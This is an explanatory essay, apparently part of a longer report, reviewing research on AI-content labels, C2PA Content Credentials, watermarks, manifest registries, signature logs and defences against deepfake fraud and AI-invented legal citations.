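Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" on three of the six AI pictures, and the rest saw "Misleading" on three. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Either label lowered the rating by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations, which would move someone with average belief to about the 39th percentile.

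*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI picture taken from real social media. Labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. Wording made more difference than it did in Germany. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the picture was made with AI and could mislead people lowered it by 0.34.

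The plain AI label barely changed how likely people said they were to share or like the post. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people also share things because they are entertaining or personally relevant, so a viewer can stop believing a picture and still share it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, cites other research in which AI labels did reduce engagement. Creators who expect lower engagement have a reason not to declare that they used AI.

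Labels seem to do even less against arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some messages were labelled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 points. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were. This makes sense because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, while a picture of an arrest is evidence only if a camera took it.

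Fake videos can influence people who know they are fake. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky tested deepfakes of people confessing to crimes or moral lapses. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, the three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants, and some participants who accepted the warning that a video was fake still relied on it when judging guilt. The samples are small, but the finding matters for blackmail and smears, where the forger mainly wants to leave an impression.

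### What happens to true stories with AI pictures?

An AI label describes how a picture was made, but many people use it to judge whether the story is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States whether the claims in 24 posts were true. The posts combined true and false claims with real and AI-made pictures, six of each combination. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI picture, and for the last group the researchers mislabelled one picture in three. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

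| Post | Effect of labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | More people rejected the claim |
| True claim, AI picture | Fewer people believed the claim |
| False claim, real photograph | Fewer people rejected the claim |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear change |

The benefit in the first row was small. People correctly rejected false claims 84.9% of the time when the AI picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The losses in the next two rows outweighed this benefit, so people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The third row is a particular concern because anyone can put a false caption on a real photograph without using AI. Participants also kept relying on the labels when a third of the labels were wrong.

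The experiment was artificial in some ways. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked people to look for false claims, which probably made them warier than they would be at home. The researchers also found too few true stories with AI pictures, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones.

In an experiment with 433 people, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang found that a label disclosing AI use made correct written science posts less credible. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about the study, adds that the label made false posts more credible. Labels made false content less credible in the picture experiments, so other researchers should repeat this study before regulators act on it. The results may differ because readers regard a machine as more neutral than a person on scientific matters, which would not apply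 to a picture of a riot.

Explaining why AI was used helps a little. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-made news pictures when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. The AI pictures still reduced trust in the publisher compared with photographs.

### Do labels make unlabelled posts more believable?

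When a platform marks some posts as suspect, people may assume that it has checked the rest. Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect after finding it with fact-check warnings on headlines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found something similar for AI labels. Participants who had seen labels rated the unlabelled pictures about 2 points higher on the 100-point scale, a fifth of the direct effect. Some extra trust is reasonable, because six of the twelve posts in that experiment contained AI pictures, but only three of the nine unlabelled posts did. Ratings rose by 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI pictures, though the sample was too small to show that these increases differ.

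These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of fakes a platform must label to reduce average belief in them. Suppose a label lowers belief in a fake by 9.1 points and the presence of labels raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 1.9. Labelling a third of fakes, the overall rate in Indicator's first audit, would reduce average belief by about 1.8 points, while labelling 14%, Instagram's rate in the second audit, would increase it by about 0.4. The break-even point is about 17%. If the rise is only 1.1 points, it is about 11%, and Instagram's labels would slightly reduce average belief. People who see fewer labels would probably also infer less from their absence, so the calculation shows a risk and not a measured harm.

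Pennycook and colleagues found that marking checked headlines as verified gave people less reason to treat unmarked ones as approved. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way, and a Content Credential from a camera could serve as such a label.

### Do people trust a photograph more when it has a credential?

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested credentials on 6,114 adults in Britain, Norway and the United States in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. Each participant read previews of six news articles with photographs. Some previews had no credential and some had only the Content Credentials logo. Others added the photograph's source, date and place, or a full panel that also described the edits and how the publisher had verified the picture. Compared with no credential, trust in the news outlet rose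 by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale with the logo, 0.29 with the source details and 0.50 with the full panel. The gains were slightly larger for less trusted outlets.

This result is encouraging for honest publishers, but participants could not check what they read. Trattner and colleagues made up some details that weren't public and described the edits with the same placeholder text throughout. Participants responded to the appearance of detail, so a forger who adds a convincing panel to a fake news page would probably gain trust too.

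An earlier experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), showed 595 people in Britain and the United States social media posts with provenance information and found that the information often lowered trust. Trattner and colleagues summarise the result as better detection of manipulated content but less trust in credible sources. The setting may explain the difference, because readers can take a list of edits as a sign of diligence under a newspaper's headline but as an admission of tampering on a stranger's post.

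Many people don't take in a label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read an article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article came with either a news agency photograph or a closely matched AI picture, each with or without a caption giving its origin. Of those who saw the real photograph, 47.2% said afterwards that it was AI-made when it had no caption, and 42.9% said so when it had one. Of those who saw the AI picture with a caption stating that it was AI-generated, only 51.6% said it was. People had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing, although they had spent over 90 seconds on the page on average.

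This experiment also measured whether people signed up for the site's newsletter, a choice with a small real consequence. In each of the four groups, between 36.5% and 39.3% signed up. People who believed the picture was AI-made signed up about 10 percentage points less often, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief drives the behaviour, but they did not assign beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the site may have been more likely to think its pictures were fake.

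### What does a missing credential mean?

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pictures are fake and no fake carries a camera credential. How strongly a missing credential suggests that a picture is fake then depends on how many of the 900 genuine pictures have one.

| Genuine pictures with a credential | Genuine pictures without | Fakes without | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
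| 5% | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18.2% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 52.6% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 91.7% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". That is nearly right while adoption is low, as it is today. At 5% adoption, a missing credential would raise a 10% chance that an item is fake to only 10.5%. The description becomes wrong as adoption grows, because a missing credential becomes stronger evidence of a fake.

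Suppose that a tenth of pictures are fake, both worldwide and in a war zone, and that no fakes carry credentials. If 90% of genuine pictures worldwide carry credentials, a picture without them has a 53% chance of being fake. But the people who take genuine pictures without credentials are unlikely to be a random sample of photographers. Suppose that only 5% of genuine pictures from the war zone carry credentials, because people there use old phones or remove metadata for their own safety. A picture from there without credentials then has a 10.5% chance of being fake. An editor who applies the worldwide figure will overestimate the risk fivefold and may reject genuine pictures from the witnesses most harmed by being disbelieved.

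Honest people already suffer when others can't tell who used AI. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, described as written by either a person or AI. Profiles attributed to AI were trusted less only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of both. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, describes Amazon's bookshop as that kind of mix, where suspicion can fall on any title. Human authors who can't prove they wrote their books have little defence against a review that accuses them of using AI.

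### How can a real photograph get an AI label?

Deceivers can exploit people's habit of treating an AI label as proof that an image is fake. In the reversal attack described by Young and colleagues, the attacker makes a trivial AI edit to a real image. For example, an attacker might use AI to erase only a litter bin from a real photograph of a police officer beating a protester. A platform that reads only the editing tool's watermark would then label the photograph as AI-made, and people who see the label may conclude that the beating never happened.

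The attacker doesn't need a stolen key or any technical skill. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show a small copy of the original photograph and mark the area that changed, so viewers can see that only the litter bin was removed. This works for viewers who open the tool. Young and colleagues also worry that compulsory visible marks will discourage people from opening it, and the experiments on labels suggest they are right.

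The same thing can happen by accident. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was labelling real photographs "Made with AI" after minor edits. Meta changed the label to "AI Info", which is vaguer and links to further details.

### Who benefits when people doubt real footage?

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can also call it fake. In January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a real video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Michigan was AI-made, although many other people had filmed the same crowd. Officials also wrongly call recordings fake. In 2021 the authorities in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of a teenage cheerleader vaping, and prosecutors later abandoned the claim for lack of proof.

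AI detectors can make denials of authentic content more convincing. Young and colleagues warn that people use detection results to dismiss such content, and cite Mahsa Alimardani's January 2026 article in The Atlantic about the use of doubt as a weapon in Iran.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling a true scandal misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then of a hypothetical response from the politician. Politicians who falsely claimed misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video. These experiments predate today's cheap and realistic video generators, so video may now be easier to deny.

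A camera credential makes it harder to deny that footage is real, if the person filming had a device that signs its recordings. In the Michigan case, the best rebuttal was the large number of independent recordings, which a single forger could not easily have produced and which required no credentials.

### Should people check, or should software block?

For about a decade, browsers displayed a company's legal name beside the web address if the site had an extended validation certificate. To issue one, a certificate authority had to confirm that the company legally existed, usually from official records. A bank's customers could therefore see its registered name by glancing at the address bar, without having to look it up in a register.

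*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson et al., 2019) reports a large field experiment in which some Chrome users no longer saw a website's certified company name in the address bar. Most measures of behaviour did not change. In separate surveys, none of 14 versions of the company-name and web-address displays significantly affected people's understanding of a login page's identity or security. Chrome and Firefox dropped the name from the address bar later that year. The name could also mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and got a certificate in that name, which is also the name of a large payments company.

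The field experiment is stronger evidence than the surveys because it recorded what people did on real websites. The address-bar sign failed mainly because it could protect only people who noticed when it was missing, and most honest sites didn't have it either. A Content Credentials logo has the same weakness, since nearly all pictures online lack the logo and a fake without it doesn't stand out.

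Warnings that interrupt people work much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates, probably in part because many of those warnings were for honest sites that had set up their certificates badly.

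Automatic blocking doesn't depend on the user's attention. Chrome rejects an unlogged certificate whether or not the user has heard of Certificate Transparency, and Singapore's phone companies can stop a text with an unregistered sender name before anyone reads it. But blocking also stops honest people who haven't registered or signed. In the example of 1,000 pictures, a platform that blocked everything without a credential would remove 855 genuine pictures along with the 100 fakes if 5% of genuine pictures had credentials, and 90 genuine pictures if 90% did.

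A platform could instead interrupt viewers only when a picture has a credential that fails its check. This would catch careless tampering, but a forger can avoid the warning by removing the credential. It would also flag honest publishers' pictures, because an expired certificate or routine recompression can make a genuine credential fail. If faults like these caused most warnings, viewers would soon learn to click past the warnings.

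## Can content labels and registries be combined?

Routine recompression can make a genuine credential fail its check, and if the credential is stripped from the file, there is nothing to check. In both cases, an outside record can sometimes supply the missing information. Content Credentials already depend on one such record, the trust list, and publishers and software companies have been adding others.

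### A list of news publishers

The newspaper's editing program signs Priya's flood photograph, and C2PA's trust list shows that the program is approved, but neither shows that the newspaper stands behind the picture. IPTC (2026) explains that only hardware and software can now sign a manifest, so a publisher adds its name through a second signature, called an identity assertion. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, sets the rules for that signature. The signature needs its own certificate, and checking tools need another list to judge it by. The working group has named IPTC's Verified News Publishers List as one that every compliant tool must support.

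To be listed as a verified news publisher, an organisation applies to IPTC through an officer authorised to act for it. IPTC confirms that the organisation is real and publishes news, then issues a credential that lasts a year. The publisher normally gets its certificate from one of five authorities, which must also confirm that the organisation is registered and that the applicant represents it. IPTC's certificate policy, updated on 2 November 2026, excludes certificates that a software vendor uses to sign for several customers. Listing such a certificate would make every customer of that vendor a verified news publisher.

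IPTC does not judge whether a publisher's stories are true. Its credential policy gives three example grounds for withdrawal: false details in the application, use of the keys by someone else, and a request from the publisher. A listed broadcaster could therefore sign a false story and stay on the list. That limit seems wise, because a trade body that removed publishers for inaccuracy would have to settle political disputes about the news.

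IPTC's list is short. It opened in September 2024 with three broadcasters, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Germany's WDR (IPTC, 2024). In November 2026 IPTC's page about the list also named Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, Norway's NTB and Ireland's RTÉ, and IPTC said more were on the way. All eight are public broadcasters or news agencies in Europe or Canada. IPTC's early policy gave priority to publishers whose identity was easy to prove, so readers can infer almost nothing about a newspaper from its absence.

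Cost may deter some publishers. The certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, but IPTC says that most of the expense is in fitting the signing system into a newsroom's existing software. In July, IPTC knew of only one commercial product with built-in support for the method it recommends.

IPTC keeps expired certificates on the list so that people can still check old material. Revoked certificates can stay there too, and IPTC warns that tools should not trust a certificate merely because it is listed. Using the list safely therefore depends on revocation checks, which C2PA leaves optional.

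IPTC also advises publishers to strip every earlier manifest from a picture before publishing it, then add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects sources, because few tools can yet redact part of a manifest reliably. But it removes the phone's signature from Priya's picture, so the reader has to rely on the newspaper for the place, the time and the claim that a camera took the picture.

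### How a stripped credential comes back

Suppose the newspaper hides a watermark containing a reference number in the photograph and puts a copy of the manifest in a manifest store. A website then strips the manifest from the file. A reader's checking tool can recover it in five steps:

1. The tool looks for a manifest in the file and finds none.
2. It runs a watermark decoder and reads the reference number.
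3. It sends the number to the store, which returns the manifest.
4. It checks the manifest's signature and traces the certificate to a trust list.
5. It computes the hash of the reader's file and compares it with the hash in the manifest.

C2PA calls the watermark a "soft binding" and the hash a "hard binding". A fingerprint can also be a soft binding. C2PA has published a common interface for these searches, and Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a working service that uses TrustMark, Adobe's watermark.

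The second step is awkward because the tool has no information about whose watermark to look for. Companies keep most watermarking methods secret, and C2PA currently requires a tool to query every watermarking system on its approved list. IPTC describes a remedy called signposting, in which the publisher adds a simple open watermark that identifies the system behind the main one. C2PA's guidance covers signposting, but as of July its binding specification did not include it.

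TrustMark is open, so anyone can study it and work out how to remove it. IPTC considers it suitable only against accidental loss.

### Sixty combinations, two good outcomes

Young and colleagues worked out what a checking tool could conclude if a company used all three labels and linked them. They assumed that the company made and signed the picture on its own secure servers and kept databases linking each watermark and fingerprint to a manifest.

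Young and colleagues gave the manifest three possible results: present with a matching hash, present with a hash that doesn't match, and absent. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five, including a match to a manifest that is no longer in the store and no response from the store. That makes 75 combinations, of which they count 60 as possible. Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence, and those 20 reduce to the first two rows of this table.

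| What the tool finds | What it means | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | An exact copy of what the company signed | High |
| No valid manifest in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored one with a matching hash | An exact copy that has lost its manifest | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a different hash | Someone or something has changed the file | Low |
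| Only a matching fingerprint | The file resembles something in the database | Lowest |
| Nothing | The file never had labels, or has lost them all | None |

The figure of 20 out of 60 is a count of cases, not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to end up in the bottom row until more companies use C2PA.

A fingerprint alone never produces high confidence, and a watermark does so only when the hash also matches. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the others to investigators. This would keep weak evidence away from people who might trust it too much, but would also hide useful leads from careful readers.

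The labels can also fail together. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 copies of a picture lose the manifest and 100 lose the watermark. If the losses are unrelated, about 70 copies lose both. But the copies that lose the watermark are probably the most heavily processed, and if all of them also lose the manifest, 100 copies lose both. Jia and colleagues warn against combining such signals into a single score, because the score hides their shared weaknesses and their disagreements.

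### Why the right record can fail the exact match

A manifest lost on a social network can rarely be recovered with high confidence, because the network has also resized and recompressed the picture. The watermark may survive and lead to the correct manifest, but the manifest's hash no longer matches the file. Even a site that removes only the metadata can break the match, because the hash usually covers the camera's Exif data as well as the picture.

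The tool can't just ignore the mismatch. Suppose the photograph is 1,000 pixels square and shows a water-depth gauge. A forger changes the number on the gauge, which fills 40 by 20 pixels, or 0.08% of the picture. A watermark spread across the whole image would almost certainly survive this, so the tool would again find the right manifest and a hash that doesn't match. Neither check can distinguish this forgery from harmless compression, because both edits change the hash and leave the watermark readable.

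IPTC recommends that stores keep a thumbnail of the original so that people can confirm that the record belongs to the picture. A thumbnail would expose a watermark copied onto an unrelated photograph, but not the altered gauge, because the number fills only 8 by 4 pixels in a thumbnail 200 pixels wide. Anyone who carefully compared the picture with a full-size original would see the change, but storing originals costs far more.

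Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding new manifests to the versions they make. The registry would then matter less, because each version would carry a matching credential.

### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A file can also keep both labels even though they indicate different histories. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes how to produce such files without breaking any cryptography. The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and made seven versions of each, for 3,500 test images. One version had no labels, and the other six carried Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta, to mark them as AI-generated.

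Of those six, one had no credential and another had an accurate one stating that an AI model created the image. The other four had a misleading credential that recorded an edit in a photo editor and did not mention AI. Three of these four had first gone through compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot. The C2PA standard permits the misleading credential because it doesn't require signers to declare that AI made an image.

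Meta's watermark survived every alteration. The decoder read 99.9% of the bits correctly in the unaltered marked images and at least 90.2% after each alteration, above the study's cut-off of 75%. The researchers also put one image through Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site reported that the image was AI-generated when it carried the honest credential, but that a person had edited it when it carried the misleading one. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A forger who signed through an approved program would not trigger that warning.

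The study's remedy is to read both labels and compare them. This sorted all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 contradictory ones. The perfect score mainly reflects the strength of the watermark, because the comparison is trivial once the decoder has read the mark. An unmarked image would be mistaken for a marked one by chance less than once in a trillion tries. But the researchers tested only one watermark and only still images, included no genuine photographs, and did not test attempts to remove or forge the mark.

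Those omissions matter because a contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which label is wrong. If an enemy copies an AI company's watermark onto Priya's photograph, the forged mark will conflict with her genuine credential, and the study's rule would class her picture as an "authenticated fake". A tool should show both results and let a person investigate. A forger can also avoid the conflict by removing the watermark from an AI-generated image before signing it, so that nothing contradicts the valid credential.

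The comparison would be most useful for catching careless mistakes. A designer might retouch an AI-generated picture in an ordinary editing program, which would then sign it without recording that AI was used. The study suggests that C2PA could require such programs to check for existing watermarks before signing. Each program would then need access to every major company's watermark detector.

### Who keeps the manifest stores?

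Companies own most stores. IPTC says that watermark databases can be costly to maintain and that all the systems are commercial, so it recommends no particular provider. Young and colleagues leave open whether the industry should build one central collection of stores or link many separate ones.

Whoever runs a store learns from each search that somebody at a particular internet address is examining a particular picture. If a company keeps its decoder secret, the tool may have to send the company the whole picture. A reporter who checks a leaked photograph against every approved watermarking system could therefore alert a long list of companies. Signposting would reduce the number of companies alerted to one.

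A store could also be designed so that its operator learns less about what people look up. Some services that check for leaked passwords receive only the first few characters of a scrambled password and return every entry that begins with them, and the user's computer finds the match. If a store of a billion manifests sorted its records into about a million groups, each search would return about 950 of them. At 20 kilobytes each, that is 19 megabytes, which is acceptable for a reporter checking one important picture but too much for someone scrolling through a feed.

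Recovery also creates a risk for the people named in the record. IPTC says that C2PA metadata is removable by design, partly so that users keep control of it. Restoring the metadata after someone removes it weakens that control. If the documentary maker in WITNESS's scenario noticed her name in the clip's manifest and stripped the manifest, a watermark could still lead to a stored copy that names her. A store should therefore hold only what the signer deliberately made public, and people need a way to delete their records.

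When a manifest store closes, its watermarks remain in the pictures but no longer lead to a manifest. Files that contain their own manifests are unaffected, but others would lose their provenance records. These include files in formats that cannot hold a manifest, for which C2PA's guidance recommends external stores. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organisations to consider the reputation and stability of any third party that keeps their provenance records. A newspaper could reduce the risk by keeping its own copies of the records and agreeing with the store, before signing up, that another operator may take over the reference numbers.

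### Public logs for signed statements

A manifest store helps people find a credential, but it doesn't reveal unauthorized ones. If someone steals a news agency's key and signs a fake photograph, the agency may not find out until the picture spreads. Certificate Transparency deals with the same problem for websites by making each new certificate public.

Software developers already use a similar system called Sigstore, a free signing service. It confirms that a developer controls an email address or similar account, then issues a certificate that lasts ten minutes. The developer signs the software, and the signature goes into a public append-only log. Because the log entry shows that the signing took place within the ten minutes, the developer can discard the signing key afterwards, which leaves little for a thief to steal. Such short-lived certificates would also have limited the damage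 in Nikon's case, where the company could not withdraw the forgeries without withdrawing every owner's proof.

The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group has designed a more general version for signed statements about any kind of product. The signer submits a statement to a log service, which checks it against published rules, records it and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof like the one in the four-entry example, so a checker can test the receipt without contacting the service.

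Media companies and researchers have tried this approach on a small scale. Microsoft researchers built a prototype called AMP around 2020, in which publishers signed manifests and a ledger governed by a group of media organisations recorded them. Reuters and Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford and the University of Southern California, recorded photographs of the 2020–21 presidential transition on distributed ledgers. Young and colleagues trace C2PA back to Microsoft's early work, but C2PA does not require a log.

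Logging every photograph would be impractical and would expose when and how often people take pictures. Logging only the signatures of listed news publishers would be much easier, since even a large news agency signs far fewer pictures in a day than certificate authorities issue certificates. Each publisher could then watch the log for entries it didn't make. But someone who stole a publisher's signing key would not log the fake, so this would work only if checking tools rejected unlogged publisher signatures, as browsers reject unlogged certificates.

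### What electronic passports have that photographs lack

Border authorities have combined a signed label with a shared registry for about twenty years. The chip in an electronic passport holds the traveller's details and photograph, along with a hash of each set of data. The issuing state signs the hashes. At the border, a passport reader recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and traces it to the state's root key, which the border authority must already have. States exchange these keys directly or through a directory run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

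The signature on a passport chip was of little use until states shared the keys needed to check it. In 2008 the researcher Jeroen van Beek copied passport chips, replaced the photographs and signed the altered data himself. Reader software that ICAO used accepted the altered chips. Few states were then using ICAO's key directory, so many border posts could not have told his key from a government's. Similarly, a tool that doesn't consult the trust list can't tell a homemade Content Credential from one signed by a trusted issuer.

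Later chips can also prove that they aren't copies. Each chip holds a secret key that never leaves it, and the device reading it sends a random number that only a chip with that key can answer correctly. This wouldn't work for a photograph, because anyone can copy all of its data.

Border control has two further advantages. An officer or a gate compares the signed photograph with the traveller's face, whereas a reader of Priya's newspaper can't compare her picture with the street it shows. The check is also compulsory, and a passport with a faulty chip leads to closer inspection, while an unsigned picture online does not.

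Forgers have responded by targeting the passport application. In 2018 a German activist group obtained a genuine passport with a photograph that blended the faces of one of its members and the politician Federica Mogherini. Every signature was valid because the passport office had accepted the blended photograph, much as a land registry can accept a forged transfer. Since May 2025 Germany has required applicants to have their photographs taken at the passport office or by an approved provider who sends the file securely.

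### Replacing a signature algorithm

Passports also show how long it takes to replace a signature method. A state can't re-sign the chips in passports it has already issued, but it can use a new method for new ones, and most passports last no more than ten years. If a state switched today, nearly all the old chips would have expired by the end of 2036, whereas photographs have no expiry date.

C2PA's original signature methods rely on elliptic curves or RSA. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both by working out the secret key from the public one. A forger could then sign a new fake with a key that a broadcaster used in 2026. A timestamp would normally show that the signature was made later, but timestamp services have used the same kinds of signature, so the forger could fake the date too. Genuine pictures would lose their value as evidence because nobody could distinguish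 them from later forgeries.

The remedy is to add a new signature or timestamp while the old method is still secure. This proves that the old signature existed before anyone could have forged it. C2PA's guidance already describes how a later program can timestamp an earlier program's signature, though mainly for cameras that were offline when they signed.

A registry can add quantum-resistant signatures with far less data than the owners of individual files would need. Signing a billion records one by one with ML-DSA-44, the quantum-resistant method that Merkle Tree Certificates may use, would produce 2.4 terabytes of signatures. If the registry arranges the records in a Merkle tree, it needs to sign only the root. It has to do this before the old signature method fails, because a later signature proves nothing about records that arrived between the failure and the new signature.

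Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to forge signatures made with the older methods. In November 2024 a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, proposed ending the use of those methods in government systems by 2035, but a registry that waits until then takes a risk. Cameras are harder to update because many hold their keys in secure chips that may be unable to run a new method. Some photographers would have to replace their cameras or rely on a signature added later by software.

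A registry cannot update copies that people have already saved. But known quantum attacks weaken SHA-256 much less than they weaken the signatures on those copies, so a reader with an exact copy could compute its hash and look for it among the registry's renewed records. A recompressed copy would have no matching hash, and the reader could find the right record only through its watermark.

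## Which defence suits which deception?

Manifest stores and signature logs help someone who has a file to check, but not an accountant who gets a call from a fake chief executive or a judge reading a brief that cites a case no court decided. The right defence depends on what record the claim would have left if it were true. In the five cases below, that ranges from a published judgment to no record.

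### An invented court case

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. An invented case can have a believable name, court and date, so close reading may not expose it, but looking it up usually will. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in a public database and flags any it can't find.

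Looking up a case can reveal that it is fictitious, whether a person or an AI invented it. In October 2026 the High Court in London heard a challenge to a decision to prosecute a child. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the prosecutor's written record relied on a 2024 case called *R v J*, which did not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 decision with a similar name. The judges called the matter "unsatisfactory" but ruled that it didn't change the outcome, and they didn't have to establish whether AI was involved.

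Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The quarterly counts fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026. The fourth quarter had 117 after 54 days, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

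Part of the fall may be due to delays in collecting cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 940 of its 2,334 entries date from before 2026, but it held only about 712 when that year began. Charlotin has evidently kept finding older cases, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. The database also omits fake citations that no court noticed.

Most of the people caught had no lawyer, though Hicks counts more than 800 decisions involving licensed lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Someone without a lawyer may not know that a lookup service exists. Courts could run the check on every brief at filing, so that it doesn't depend on the person who made the mistake.

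In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court set out lawyers' duty to check AI research against authoritative sources. It named several, including the National Archives' collection of judgments and the government's legislation database, which amounts to a list of approved registries. The court said a public rebuke alone would rarely be enough for a lawyer who puts fake material before a judge. Other penalties include costs orders, referral to a regulator and, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

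A lookup shows that a source exists, but not that it supports the argument. In *Ayinde*, the barrister's written case also said that a housing statute requires councils to provide accommodation while they review certain decisions. The statute is real, but it says only that they "may" do so. Hicks adds that AI tools sometimes cite decisions that a later court has set aside, though subscription services track such rulings. These errors take a careful reader to catch, and they may become the main problem as invented sources become less common.

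Fake cases do the most damage when a judgment cites them. Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which the state's supreme court vacated a trial judge's order because of fabricated citations, and a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled for the same reason. If nobody had noticed the fabrications, a later search for one of the fake cases would have found a genuine ruling that cited it.

A text watermark would add little here because it could show that AI had helped to write the brief, which courts generally allow, but not that a citation was false. Citations still need checking even when the AI has access to legal databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialist legal research tools with such access still produced false material 17% to 33% of the time.

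### A fake finance chief

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. After a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five bank accounts over a week, the South China Morning Post reported. According to Fortune (2024), the employee had been suspicious at first but put the doubts aside.

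The police concluded that this was a recording, though people often describe it as a live deepfake. According to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the fraudsters built it from public video and audio, and the employee never interacted with anyone on screen. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The police suggest asking a caller to turn their head or answer a personal question. Either test would probably have exposed the recording, but both are weaker against software that swaps faces during a live call.

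Hanging up and calling the finance chief on the number in the company directory works against both. The fraudsters control the message, the meeting and any phone number they supply, but they don't control where that call goes. The directory serves as a small registry because the company entered the number before the fraudsters appeared. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* advises customers not to verify a request with contact details from the message itself. According to Dezeen, the Arup employee discovered the fraud by raising the payments with headquarters, which would have prevented the loss if done a week earlier.

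A successful callback proves only that whoever answers the recorded number confirms the payment. A fraudster can defeat this check by getting the directory changed first, hijacking the executive's phone number or recruiting an insider. If nobody answers, the payment should wait.

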